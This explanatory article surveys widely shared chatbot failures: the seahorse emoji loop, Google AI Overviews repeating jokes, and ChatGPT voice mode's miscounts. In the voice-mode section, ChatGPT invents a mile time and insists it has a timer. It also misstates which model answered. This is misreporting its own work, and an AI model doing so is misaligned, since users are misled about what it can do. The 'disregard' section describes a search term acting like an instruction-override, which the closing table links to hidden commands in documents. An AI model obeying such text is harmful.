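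The most dramatic example came from Gemini on the chat platform Discord. Its reply included "I am a prison for emojis" and "Please, make it stop". @arm1st1ce's post of the reply got about 740 likes, while a copy on Reddit got more than 18,000 upvotes. Whoever set up the Discord bot may have given it instructions about its personality, so the tone may not have been Gemini's usual one. Vogel's explanation accounts for the repeated attempts without assuming that the model feels anything.

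Futurism's *In Its Confusion* interpreted the "stammering" as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy could explain why Claude changed its answer after the user questioned it, but it explains the response to the original question less well, because the wording "Is there a seahorse emoji?" doesn't suggest that the user wants to hear yes.

### How later models answer

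Even in 2025, some chatbots got the question right. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI identified the Mandela effect, while ChatGPT got stuck in a loop. Gemini also mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit, so it had evidently learned or looked up the answer. In replies from November 2025 on Artificial Analysis, one model offered a carousel horse and explained that Unicode has no seahorse. Another first presented a merman as the seahorse emoji, then said that no official one existed. These replies contradict Spicker's claim that models almost never recognise that the emoji does not exist.

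The most recent test with named models is Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, in which five models, including GPT-5.4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all chose "No" over "Yes" and "Maybe". Sonar Pro cited Emojipedia, so it did not depend on memory. The test checks only whether models claim that the emoji exists. A model that picks "No" from a list might still start the loop when a user asks it to send a seahorse emoji, because the request implies that there is one.

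Opper's panel did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, and no published test appears to have asked either model the seahorse question. As with the car wash question, a model might answer correctly only because many articles have covered the question, so asking about other plausible but missing emoji, such as a dragonfly, would be a better test.

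## Google's AI Overviews: from glue on pizza to "disregard"

A chatbot that says a seahorse emoji exists usually relies on what its model learned in training. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above many search results, also depend on web pages, so an Overview can be wrong because the model accurately summarized a bad page. Google launched the feature for US users on May 14, 2024. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which it recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock every day.

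### How Google makes an Overview

Google shows an Overview for only some searches. Its ranking systems look for relevant pages, and a customized version of its Gemini model writes a summary with links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compares this to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to the model's input so that the model does not have to answer from its training alone.

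Google argues in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of May 2024, that Overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way other products might. It attributes their mistakes to misreading searches or the wording on web pages, and to a shortage of good pages.

One early answer shows the second of these causes. When asked which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google replied that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. In *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, Morris (2024) traced the error to a university page about alumni who share a president's name. The page was accurate, but the Overview did not reflect the part that explained the list.

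### Glue on pizza

When people asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, the Overview suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* identifies the source as a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier in almost the same words. Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year under a data-sharing agreement.

The advice to eat rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. A company that makes geological software had republished the article on its website, which may have made Google's systems more likely to treat it as serious. Hardly any other pages discuss how many rocks to eat, a gap that Google calls a "data void". According to Google, the Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that did. Even an accurate summary of satire gives bad advice if it doesn't say that the source was joking.

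Google first responded that such searches were very uncommon. That is plausible for the question about rocks, but Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* objects that people ordinarily use search engines for questions like how to make cheese stick to pizza, and that the older version of Google answered this one well. In its blog post, Google attributes the glue answer to sarcastic posts on discussion forums rather than to a data void, though it generally considers forums a good source of first-hand information.

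The post also announced more than a dozen changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical searches that should not get an Overview, and restricted Overviews on searches where they had not been helpful. It limited the use of satire, and limited the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead people. It also tightened the rules for health searches.

Overviews became less common. The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) reports that only one of the six searches Google had used to demonstrate the feature still consistently produced an Overview. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites an estimate by the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with an Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's set of searches was unrepresentative.

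Google also reported that it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that showed an Overview. That figure counts harmful, obscene and otherwise prohibited content, so it doesn't include ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong year for a president's graduation.

The new limits did not stop Overviews from repeating some jokes as fact. In February 2025, an Overview answered the question "is tripe kosher" by saying that it depends on the religion of the cow. A reader of Language Log's *AI Overview jokes* (2025) found the line in a humorous list of questions on the Tripe Marketing Board's website. The Decoder describes an Overview that presented "Kyloren syndrome" as a real disease that mothers pass to their children. A neuroscience writer had invented it seven years earlier to expose flaws in scientific publishing.

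### News reports as a source

In June 2024, a developer named Colin McMillen found that Google was recommending glue again. For the search "how much glue to add to pizza", the Overview gave the same amount as before but cited a Business Insider article about the original error. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter there, had followed the advice and made the pizza. The Verge got the same result. When 9to5Google tried the search a day later, no Overview appeared, so Google had apparently switched it off for that search.

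Limits on satire and forum posts could not prevent this answer, because its source was a news site. The new question is also worded as if some glue belongs on a pizza, and an article quoting the original advice contains the amount. Google's featured snippets, an older feature that shows a passage from a single page, used the same information, so the problem was not confined to the language model. A search engine can find the page that best matches a question even when the writer is ridiculing the answer.

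Roytburg compares this to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s. People linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography from so many websites that the page became Google's top result for the phrase. Journalists unintentionally produced a similar effect with the glue.

News coverage can also help correct errors. Upworthy's *A factual Google search about Maria Von Trapp* describes an Overview that wrongly said she had remarried after her husband's death, although Wikipedia had it right. When the writer repeated the search, the Overview was correct and cited the Upworthy article. The citation suggests that the article helped, but Overviews can also change between searches for other reasons.

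### Fabricated screenshots

Some of the most alarming screenshots from May 2024 were fake. One appeared to show Google recommending a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. An early version of The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) treated it as real. The newspaper issued a correction on May 24, after a Google spokeswoman said the result was fake. Four days later, the Australian news site The New Daily (2024) still listed it among the advice users had received.

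Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* pointed out that Google at first called some screenshots fake without specifying which. In a later blog post, Google denied that Overviews had ever given the dangerous answers in circulation about depression, leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

The correction in The New York Times relies on Google's statement, and the article mentions no independent analysis of the image. Google has records of its own results, but it also had an obvious interest in denying this one. It advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. Repeating a search can confirm that an answer is real, as when Platformer found that Google was recommending that people eat one to three rocks a day. Failing to reproduce an answer is much weaker evidence that a screenshot is fake, especially since Google was removing some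 Overviews by hand.

Platformer considered the fake screenshots almost irrelevant, since the advice to eat rocks made nearly any screenshot seem plausible. That helps explain why a newspaper believed a fake one. But to judge how dangerous the product was, people needed to know which dangerous answers were real.

Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, had heard that developers of language models talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is that someone will take an embarrassing screenshot. The rock answer fits this description, since few people would act on it. The description fits less well for another answer, reported by The New York Times, which told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", a combination that can create harmful chlorine gas. Smaller type told them to use one and then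 the other.

### Invented idioms

In April 2025, Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky that Google would explain any made-up phrase if the user added the word "meaning". His example was "you can't lick a badger twice". According to the AI Overview, this meant you can't trick the same person twice. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) repeated the experiment with other invented phrases and got equally confident explanations. The same results page could state that Google had found no results for the exact phrase.

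The search implied that the phrase had an established meaning, and the model supplied one by interpreting the words, since there was no joke page to summarize. Orland (2025), in *Google search’s made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defends the results. A parent whose child insisted on an explanation might make a similar guess, and the badger answer is reasonable. Orland mainly objects that Google presented guesses as accepted meanings. Only one of his tests, "when you see a tortoise, spin in a circle", produced an Overview that said the phrase was not a standard expression.

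Some answers also invented sources. One claimed that "a dog never dances before sunset" came from the film *Before Sunrise*, which does not contain the line. This is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and it is more serious than a strained interpretation because it gives the reader false evidence. Checking such claims takes some care. Orland dismissed a myth about Zeus and a golden shower as another invention until readers pointed out that it is the Greek story of Danaë.

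Google responded that when people make "nonsensical" or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results and sometimes show an Overview to give context. It also said it had made improvements to keep Overviews from appearing for data voids. Google had announced better detection of nonsensical searches a year earlier, but it evidently failed to catch the made-up idioms.

### The wrong year

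In early January 2026, someone asked Google whether 2027 was next year. The Overview answered no, stating that next year was 2026. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reports that Google then appeared to disable the Overview for that exact question. Adding the words "AI Overview" to the search brought the wrong answer back. AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, ran on the newer Gemini 3 and did not make the mistake.

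A similar error had appeared in May 2025, when Overviews gave answers saying that it was not 2025. Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* says that Google fixed this on May 29 but declined to explain the cause. One plausible cause is outdated text, both in web pages and in much of the model's training data. For example, a page from 2025 that calls 2026 "next year" was correct when it was written. A product can avoid the problem by giving the model today's date and ensuring that this date takes priority over the pages.

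Google wrote in a 2024 blog post that it does not simply fix searches one by one. Its response in January 2026 seemed to do just that, because a slightly reworded question still produced the same error. Lily Ray, a search analyst, had made the same criticism after the 2025 bug.

### "Disregard" as an instruction

On May 22, 2026, a user on X posted the result of a Google search for the word "disregard". Google had long answered such searches with a dictionary definition, but the AI Overview read, "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found similar problems with "ignore", "remember", "forget", "start" and "finished". Adding the word "definition" did not seem to help.

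An ordinary link to Merriam-Webster's definition appeared further down, so the pages were not at fault. A model receives both the developer's instructions and the user's search as text, and has to separate commands from material to work on. "Disregard" on its own looks like a message to a chatbot. Google did not describe the mechanism in detail, but its statement that Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" is consistent with this explanation. Other kinds of searches also produced chatty replies, such as "I love you!" when Futurism typed "love me".

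Three days earlier, Google had announced a redesigned search box built around AI. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026) first linked the bug to the redesign, but Google said the two were unrelated and it would release a fix soon. By that afternoon, Google had stopped showing an Overview for "disregard", and news stories about the bug appeared at the top of the results, above the definition. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* also noted these stories.

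### How often Overviews are wrong

Screenshots cannot show how often AI Overviews are wrong, because people share the failures they find amusing. Several audits have tried to measure the error rate. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined searches about pregnancy and baby care. The AI company Oumi tested factual questions for The New York Times, while Xu and colleagues collected trending searches. The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), used health questions.

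| Searches | Who or what checked the Overviews | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,508 about pregnancy and baby care, published 2025 | People | 33% were inconsistent with the featured snippet, where both appeared |
| 4,326 factual questions, late 2025 and early 2026 | GPT-5 and an Oumi model | 85% gave the right answer at first, and 91% after an upgrade |
| 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages |
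| 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | GPT-4.1, using doctors' criteria | 22% made a harmful or inaccurate claim that doctors had warned against, where they had named one |

These figures measure different things. Oumi took its questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test and counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question, so an Overview could pass while making other false statements. Search Engine Land attributes the rise from 85% to 91% to Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

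Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. It prefers its own fact-checked set, which includes about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%. This largely answers the complaint about wrong reference answers, but it does not show that either set resembles ordinary searches, so the error rate in everyday use may be higher or lower than about 9%.

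Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the answers. The Decoder reports that 37% of the correct answers lacked full support with Gemini 2, and 56% with Gemini 3. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used for these checks. It compared each Overview only with the passages Google linked to, and Google's model may have used other parts of the same pages.

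Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of 98,020 claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's test. The difference may be partly because Xu and colleagues searched the full text of the pages. Of all the claims, 7.0% were missing from the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other. According to one Overview, the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but the pages it cited described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

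The true share of unsupported claims could be lower. Xu and colleagues did not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the software read them. The sample was skewed towards sports, which about half of the searches concerned.

This method also misses errors that a summary accurately repeats from a bad source. The advice to eat rocks would have counted as supported because the cited page contained it. The method would also have classed a true statement as unsupported if none of the pages mentioned it.

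In both 2024 and 2025, Google said that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but it did not publish a figure for either. Hu and colleagues could compare the two directly because both appeared in 22% of their searches. One in three of these pairs was inconsistent, which means at least one of the two features often gives incomplete or wrong information, so matching the accuracy of snippets is a modest standard.

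### Health answers and other dull errors

Xu and colleagues found that health claims had the best support, with the cited pages backing up 94.8% of them. Agnoli and colleagues applied a harder test by checking whether the answers were medically correct and complete. They used realistic questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors wrote grading criteria for each question. Answers gain points for necessary information and lose points for false or dangerous advice.

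The Overviews earned 38% of the available points. They lost most of the rest through omissions, scoring only 22% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had also named specific claims to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. In 22.2% of these cases, or about 460, the Overview included at least one such claim. Of the Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% still contained a claim the doctors had warned against.

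The results for emergencies were better. Of the 413 Overviews for questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% said so with appropriate urgency and about 21 did not.

GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so individual judgments may be wrong. In a check on 3,000 examples, however, it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than doctors agreed with one another. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, and the criteria suited longer answers than Google provides. This probably lowered the scores for completeness. The main conclusions did not change when the researchers repeated the analysis with shorter questions.

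Links to sources were a poor guide to quality. After correcting for errors by their checking software, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that carried a citation. In one answer about a child who had bumped their head, Google advised the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those without citations scored about as well as the rest.

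This complicates Google's description of Overviews as summaries of search results. The model may rely mainly on its training, or the product may add links after the model has written the answer. The linked pages may also be incomplete or out of date. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a row of links does not prove that an answer came from them.

Hu and colleagues found that only 11% of the Overviews about pregnancy and baby care included a medical safeguard, even though 97% were relevant to the question. This omission would also be hard to show in a screenshot, because a relevant answer without a warning looks normal. Parents might not notice it either, since those who already knew the warning would have had less reason to search.

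Similar errors occur outside medicine. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* reports that Google gave the phone number of AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband as a police line in Salem. The number looked like any other to callers, and he began receiving voicemails from strangers reporting erratic drivers.

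## ChatGPT's voice mode and the Husk videos

Husk films errors that any viewer can check. In 2026 he regularly asked ChatGPT's voice mode to do something simple, such as time a run or count letters, and posted the result on TikTok and X. The errors in two of the best-known videos have different causes. In the spring, ChatGPT said it had timed a run, although its voice model had no timer. In September, it miscounted the e's in "seventeen" without using the stronger model available to it.

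### Timing a mile without a timer

In the first video, Husk asks ChatGPT to start a timer for his mile run and tells it to stop a few seconds later. ChatGPT reports that he took more than ten minutes. Landymore quotes much of their argument in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*. When Husk objects that only seconds have passed, ChatGPT replies, "I promise I'm giving you the real time." Husk tells ChatGPT that it's okay to admit it can't do this. ChatGPT says he is welcome to double-check, and answers "Yup!" when he asks whether it really got ten minutes.

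The voice model worked in turns, waiting for the user to stop speaking before it processed what it had heard and replied. To measure the time between two requests, a model needs a clock, or at least a record of when each request arrived. Without either, it can still give a time it hasn't measured, because a time is the usual reply when someone stops a timer.

The journalist Laurie Segall showed the video to Altman on her podcast, *Mostly Human*. He laughed and called it a "known issue". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* quotes him estimating "maybe another year before something like that works well". He said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that OpenAI would "add the intelligence into the voice models".

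A missing tool and a lack of intelligence are separate problems. With a timer tool, the model would only have to send a command, and ordinary software would measure the time. A more intelligent model would still have no clock, but it might be better at recognising that. Landymore argues that ChatGPT should have declined the request, which it could have done without a timer. He suspects that AI companies avoid this kind of honesty because it would spoil the impression that their products know everything, but he offers no evidence of that motive. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe, which rewards guesses over admissions of ignorance, could have encouraged the same behaviour without anyone at OpenAI wanting it.

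Husk made a second video in which he played Altman's answer to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had already called keeping time "just a basic part of what I can do", and it now said that Altman meant "some voice models" and that it could time things itself. Husk asked it to time another mile and said almost immediately that he had finished. ChatGPT gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

Both invented times are believable for someone running a mile, which suggests that the model was predicting a typical result from the word "mile". The claim that it had a timer was arguably the more serious error, because a user who believed it would have kept relying on a function that did not exist. Asking ChatGPT about the timer did not reveal the error, even after it had heard OpenAI's chief executive say the function was missing.

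### Why the voice model was older

The earliest version of ChatGPT Voice used three models in a row. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. OpenAI says this let people talk to its most advanced models, but that replies were slow and information could get lost between steps.

Advanced Voice Mode, which Husk used in the spring, handled the audio in a single model. That made conversations faster, but the quality of the answers depended on that one model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* notes that voice conversations for paying users still started with GPT-4o while text chats could use GPT-5.1. The slower method remained available as an option called Standard. In July 2026, OpenAI demonstrated Standard with GPT-5.5 Instant, so the option that sounded more dated could give users the newer model.

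GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default that month. OpenAI's term for passing a question to the stronger model is delegation.

| From | Default voice model for Plus and Pro | Stronger model it could consult |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 8, 2026 | Advanced Voice Mode, from the GPT-4o era | None |
| July 8, 2026 | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.5 |
| September 9, 2026 | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan |

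In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain how delegation works. When a conversation starts, the server also opens a session with the stronger model and gives it the context, so that it is ready before the first difficult question. Delegated questions travel on a separate path from the sound. The voice model can keep talking while it waits for the result, which it then works into the conversation.

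Delegation takes time, however. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", and that they adjusted settings such as the stronger model's reasoning effort to get results sooner. If Voice delegated every question, it would lose much of the speed the new design was meant to provide.

The voice model therefore has to identify which questions it can't answer well by itself. A request for today's news clearly needs a search, but a question about the letters in "seventeen" seems to need no help, even though models that process words as tokens often get such questions wrong.

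OpenAI knew that the voice model was weaker than the models behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a safety document published at the launch, states that GPT-Live-1 performs worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. It also says that the voice model can't run code, which rules out one dependable way of counting letters unless it delegates the question.

### How "seventeen" stayed with GPT-Live-1

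Husk captioned the September clip "This is AIs thermal exhaust port", a reference to the small opening that the heroes of *Star Wars* use to destroy the Death Star. Early in the conversation, ChatGPT says that its model, GPT-6, is "pretty much" the smartest there is, but the answers were coming from GPT-Live-1, which was not delegating to another model.

ChatGPT spelled the word correctly, but its first answer was still in the conversation and may have influenced the recount. When Husk kept objecting, ChatGPT said "Alright" and stopped talking. He asked whether that meant it agreed, and it said no.

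OpenAI had seen the question before. When Husk asked GPT-Live-1 in July, it answered "two." Gizmodo reported that Jason Liu, an engineer who works with developers on OpenAI's coding product, had reposted the video of that exchange with a one-word expletive. The change from "two" to "three" does not show that the model had improved, since random sampling can produce different wrong answers.

Husk's suggestion that an objection should trigger delegation seems sensible. Simply accepting the user's correction would have produced the right answer here, but users are sometimes wrong. A recount by another model would avoid that problem, though it would add a short delay and would not help with errors the user doesn't notice.

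OpenAI has since updated the voice model. *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Plus and Pro users have had GPT-Live-1.1 since October 15. According to OpenAI, the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably. This should help when someone reads out a booking code, but it is little evidence of better counting, because a model can recognise the word "seventeen" correctly and still miscount its e's.

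OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists web search, memory and visual results among the functions available with the new model, but does not mention a timer. The July announcement of GPT-Live did not mention one either, although OpenAI said then that the new design gave the model a better sense of time. Altman's estimate of another year runs until spring 2027. According to the help page, OpenAI will retire Advanced and Standard voice on December 11, 2026, so ChatGPT users will no longer be able to repeat the mile test on the model that failed it.

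### Karpathy's argument about outdated products

When Karpathy posted in April 2026, ChatGPT Voice still used the older model. Although he had helped found OpenAI, he criticised the product, calling Advanced Voice Mode "slightly orphaned" and agreeing that it would "fumble the dumbest questions". But he objected to treating those mistakes as a measure of what AI could do, when OpenAI's best coding model could work for an hour and reorganise an entire program.

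He attributed the disagreement partly to many people having tried only a free or outdated product. But he thought it would remain even if they paid for the newest model, because recent progress had been concentrated in technical work. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives one reason for this concentration. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. This works best when software can check the result, for example by running a program to see whether it passes its tests. Advice and essays are much harder to score this way.

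Karpathy's second reason was commercial. Companies earn more from programming and other professional work, so they put more effort into improving it.

The first reason explains neither of Husk's videos very well. Software can check a letter count or a measured time at least as easily as it can test a program, so OpenAI could have trained for these tasks. The commercial explanation and the model's age fit better. However, OpenAI was probably already rebuilding the voice system when Karpathy called the old one orphaned, since Uberti and Malkani wrote in August that they had spent the previous six months on that work.

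Willison (2026) agreed with Karpathy about the gap between models and added that people had little reason to suspect such a gap. When he asked the voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended, it answered April 2024. That matched what OpenAI had said about using GPT-4o.

In July, Willison wrote that he had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because its model was too weak to be a useful brainstorming partner. He found GPT-Live "very impressive" and once talked to it for an hour while walking his dog. Willison knew enough about the models to avoid the weak one until OpenAI replaced it, but someone who knew only the name ChatGPT would have had no obvious reason to avoid it.

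### OpenAI's responsibility for the product

Someone who asked Voice to time a run got no benefit from the strength of OpenAI's coding models. OpenAI chose the model that answered, offered it under the ChatGPT name and kept it in place after text users had moved on to newer models. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, OpenAI executives acknowledged that users' lack of access to its latest models had been a limitation.

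OpenAI said in July that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT. That figure includes Dictation, which only turns speech into text, so fewer people held spoken conversations. Atty Eleti, who leads the voice product, told reporters that voice could eventually become "the primary interface to computing". Given that ambition, people can reasonably judge the product by its answers.

In May, the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Is Tired of Seeing All Those Videos of People Clowning* answered Karpathy directly that Husk's videos were not old, since he kept posting new ones. That doesn't mean the model in them was new, because a clip recorded in May could still show one from the GPT-4o era. But the clip also showed what people got when they pressed the Voice button that month, as OpenAI had yet to release a better voice model.

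The September clip is harder to dismiss as a failure of an outdated or free product. GPT-Live-1 was two months old, and OpenAI had introduced it as its smartest voice model yet. On September 9, OpenAI moved subscribers on Go, its cheapest paid plan, from GPT-Live-1 to the smaller version. If Husk recorded the clip after that change, he was probably using at least a Plus subscription.

OpenAI's presentation made it hard to tell which model had produced an answer. The September update let users choose a model for Voice with the same controls as in text chat. Someone who selected GPT-6 could still hear an answer that GPT-Live-1 had produced alone. OpenAI wrote that Voice would use the selected model when it needed to search or work through harder questions, but a listener had to know this and guess whether a question had counted as hard.

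The published test results have a similar limitation. OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on difficult science questions while GPT-Live-1 had GPT-5.5 in the background. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 ranks first on a test of customer service tasks when paired with GPT-6 Astra. These are fair tests of the combined system, but they do not show how well GPT-Live-1 answers when it fails to delegate, as happened with "seventeen".

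OpenAI's advertising gave users even less reason to think about the two models. A launch film showed three grandmothers using GPT-Live for tasks such as planning a holiday and checking facts for a lecture. According to an explanation quoted by Marketing-Interactive, the campaign avoided "leading with model architecture" and showed what the technology meant for ordinary people. This is a normal way to advertise, but the campaign's audience is unlikely to know that a question may stay with the weaker model. Landymore made the same complaint about the September clip.

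OpenAI had practical reasons for using a separate voice model. People expect a spoken reply within about a second, and Axios notes that voice usually costs more to run than text. OpenAI said that costs had fallen enough by July to offer the new models to free users. These constraints help explain why the voice model was weaker, but not why ChatGPT claimed to have a timer or to be GPT-6. When a user asked which model it was, the chatbot gave the wrong answer, even though OpenAI's help page names the voice models included in each plan.

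Karpathy's argument and this reply are compatible, since his concerns what the best models can do and the reply concerns what ChatGPT's users received.

### What Axios measured

Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026), written for chief executives, reports that Husk's videos had collected more than 15 million likes on TikTok. It also gives engagement rates, which it defines as follows:

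engagement rate = (likes + comments + shares) / followers

The average engagement rate for Instagram accounts of Husk's size was below 1%, according to the company PostEverywhere. Axios found that Husk's posts consistently exceeded 10% and that several recent ones reached 35% to 55%. The video in which ChatGPT responds to Altman had a rate of about 225%, which would mean 225,000 reactions for an account with 100,000 followers. Rates can exceed 100% because people who don't follow an account can react to its posts, and one person can like, comment and share.

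According to these figures, Husk's videos drew far more reactions than posts from accounts of similar size usually do. Axios also states that content making AI look stupid spreads "far faster" than content showing it working, but it compared Husk's videos only with an average for all kinds of accounts. Testing that claim would require comparing them with videos of AI succeeding, preferably from creators with similar audiences.

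Axios also quotes a commenter who is "instantly returned to reality" by Husk's videos whenever they start to believe that AI will replace people. Axios presents this as the general mood of the comments, and argues that viewers treat a chatbot's failure to run a timer as proof that AI can't do anything useful. Some viewers may well think so, but commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, and a like could mean only that someone found the video funny.

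In the article, Axios tells executives that this reasoning is "costing you adoption inside your own walls", meaning employees use AI less because of it. This is the writer's opinion, and Axios cites no survey of employees, no figures on their AI use and no company where use fell after the videos spread.

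## What the cases share and why the errors persist

In each of these cases, a chatbot gave a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and most people could see that it was wrong. The causes vary more. The language model itself miscounts the r's in "strawberry", but the AI Overview about glue repeated a joke from Reddit, and ChatGPT Voice had no timer. AI Overviews and Voice each take two rows in the table because their best-known errors had different causes. The last column gives examples of problems that each weakness can cause in ordinary use.

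| Failure | Where the error arises | Does reasoning or a tool remove it? | Can users spot it? | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | Model: tokens hide letters, and counting is unreliable | Reasoning usually does; code that counts letters does | Yes | A text that exceeds a character limit |
| 9.11 and altered riddles | Model: familiar text outweighs a stated detail | Reasoning helps, but not always | Yes, if they notice the changed detail | Advice to overrule parents who have already agreed to a transfusion |
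| Walking to the car wash | Model: distance outweighs an unstated condition | Reasoning helps some models | Yes for errands, less easily for unfamiliar tasks | A plan that cannot work, such as filling an electric car with petrol |
| Seahorse emoji | Model: a false claim that the emoji exists | A search does; reasoning sometimes does | Yes, because the wrong animal appears | Directions to a menu setting that does not exist |
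| Glue on pizza | Sources: a joke on a web page | Not reliably, since a search supplied the joke | Yes for glue, but not for a wrong phone number | Unsafe health advice |
| "Disregard" | Product: a search term reaches the model like a command | No; the product has to keep the two apart | Yes | An assistant that obeys a command hidden in a document |
| Timing a run | Product: no timer | A timer does | Only if the time is clearly wrong | Reliance on an invented measurement |
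| e's in "seventeen" | Product: the question stays with a weaker model | Yes, if Voice passes the question on | Yes | Weaker answers than the selected model would give |

The right fix depends on what caused the error. Voice would still have lacked a timer with a better model, and adding a timer would not help with the car wash question. But errors often reach users only when more than one thing goes wrong. Google's search system picked a satirical article about eating rocks, and the model then left out that it was satire. Voice had no timer, and its model made up a time instead of declining. Changing either the model or the product could have prevented each of these errors.

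In most of the errors that arise in the model, an answer that suits similar text displaces the right answer to the question. Datta and colleagues suggest that small models tend to answer "one" when asked to count any letter in a word because most letters in a word occur only once. When Li and colleagues hid or contradicted the distance in the car wash question, all seven models they tested moved towards "drive". Changing the errand, which decides the answer, had smaller effects that did not always go in the same direction. The invented times for Husk's mile run also fit this pattern.

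### Repairs to a single question

The fastest repair is to switch a feature off for one search, as Google did with "disregard" on the day the screenshots spread. This makes sense when an answer is dangerous and a proper repair will take time. But it doesn't fix the cause, so other wordings can still produce the error, as happened with the Overview that got next year wrong.

A developer can also train a model on the famous question. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but small changes still caused errors. Gemini failed when the researchers misspelled the word with an extra r and added a confusing remark in brackets. Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5 failed on other variants, and a made-up word also caused errors. Rabe and colleagues write that they needed only a few attempts to find these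 examples, but they give no error rate, so their screenshots don't show how common such failures were.

The same paper, published in January 2026, includes screenshots from January 7 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. That is plausible, but the screenshots do not prove it. Many web pages gave the answer by then, so a model could have learned it without any decision by the developer. Only the training data would show which happened, and the companies keep that private.

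A model can also learn a famous error from text about it. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints one model's reasoning as it counted the r's in "strawberrry", spelled with three r's at the end. The model found them at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10 and correctly answered four. Along the way, it spelled out the normal word letter by letter and wrongly stated that the word "has two R's". It may have learned that number from the many posts that quote it, but it could also have miscounted.

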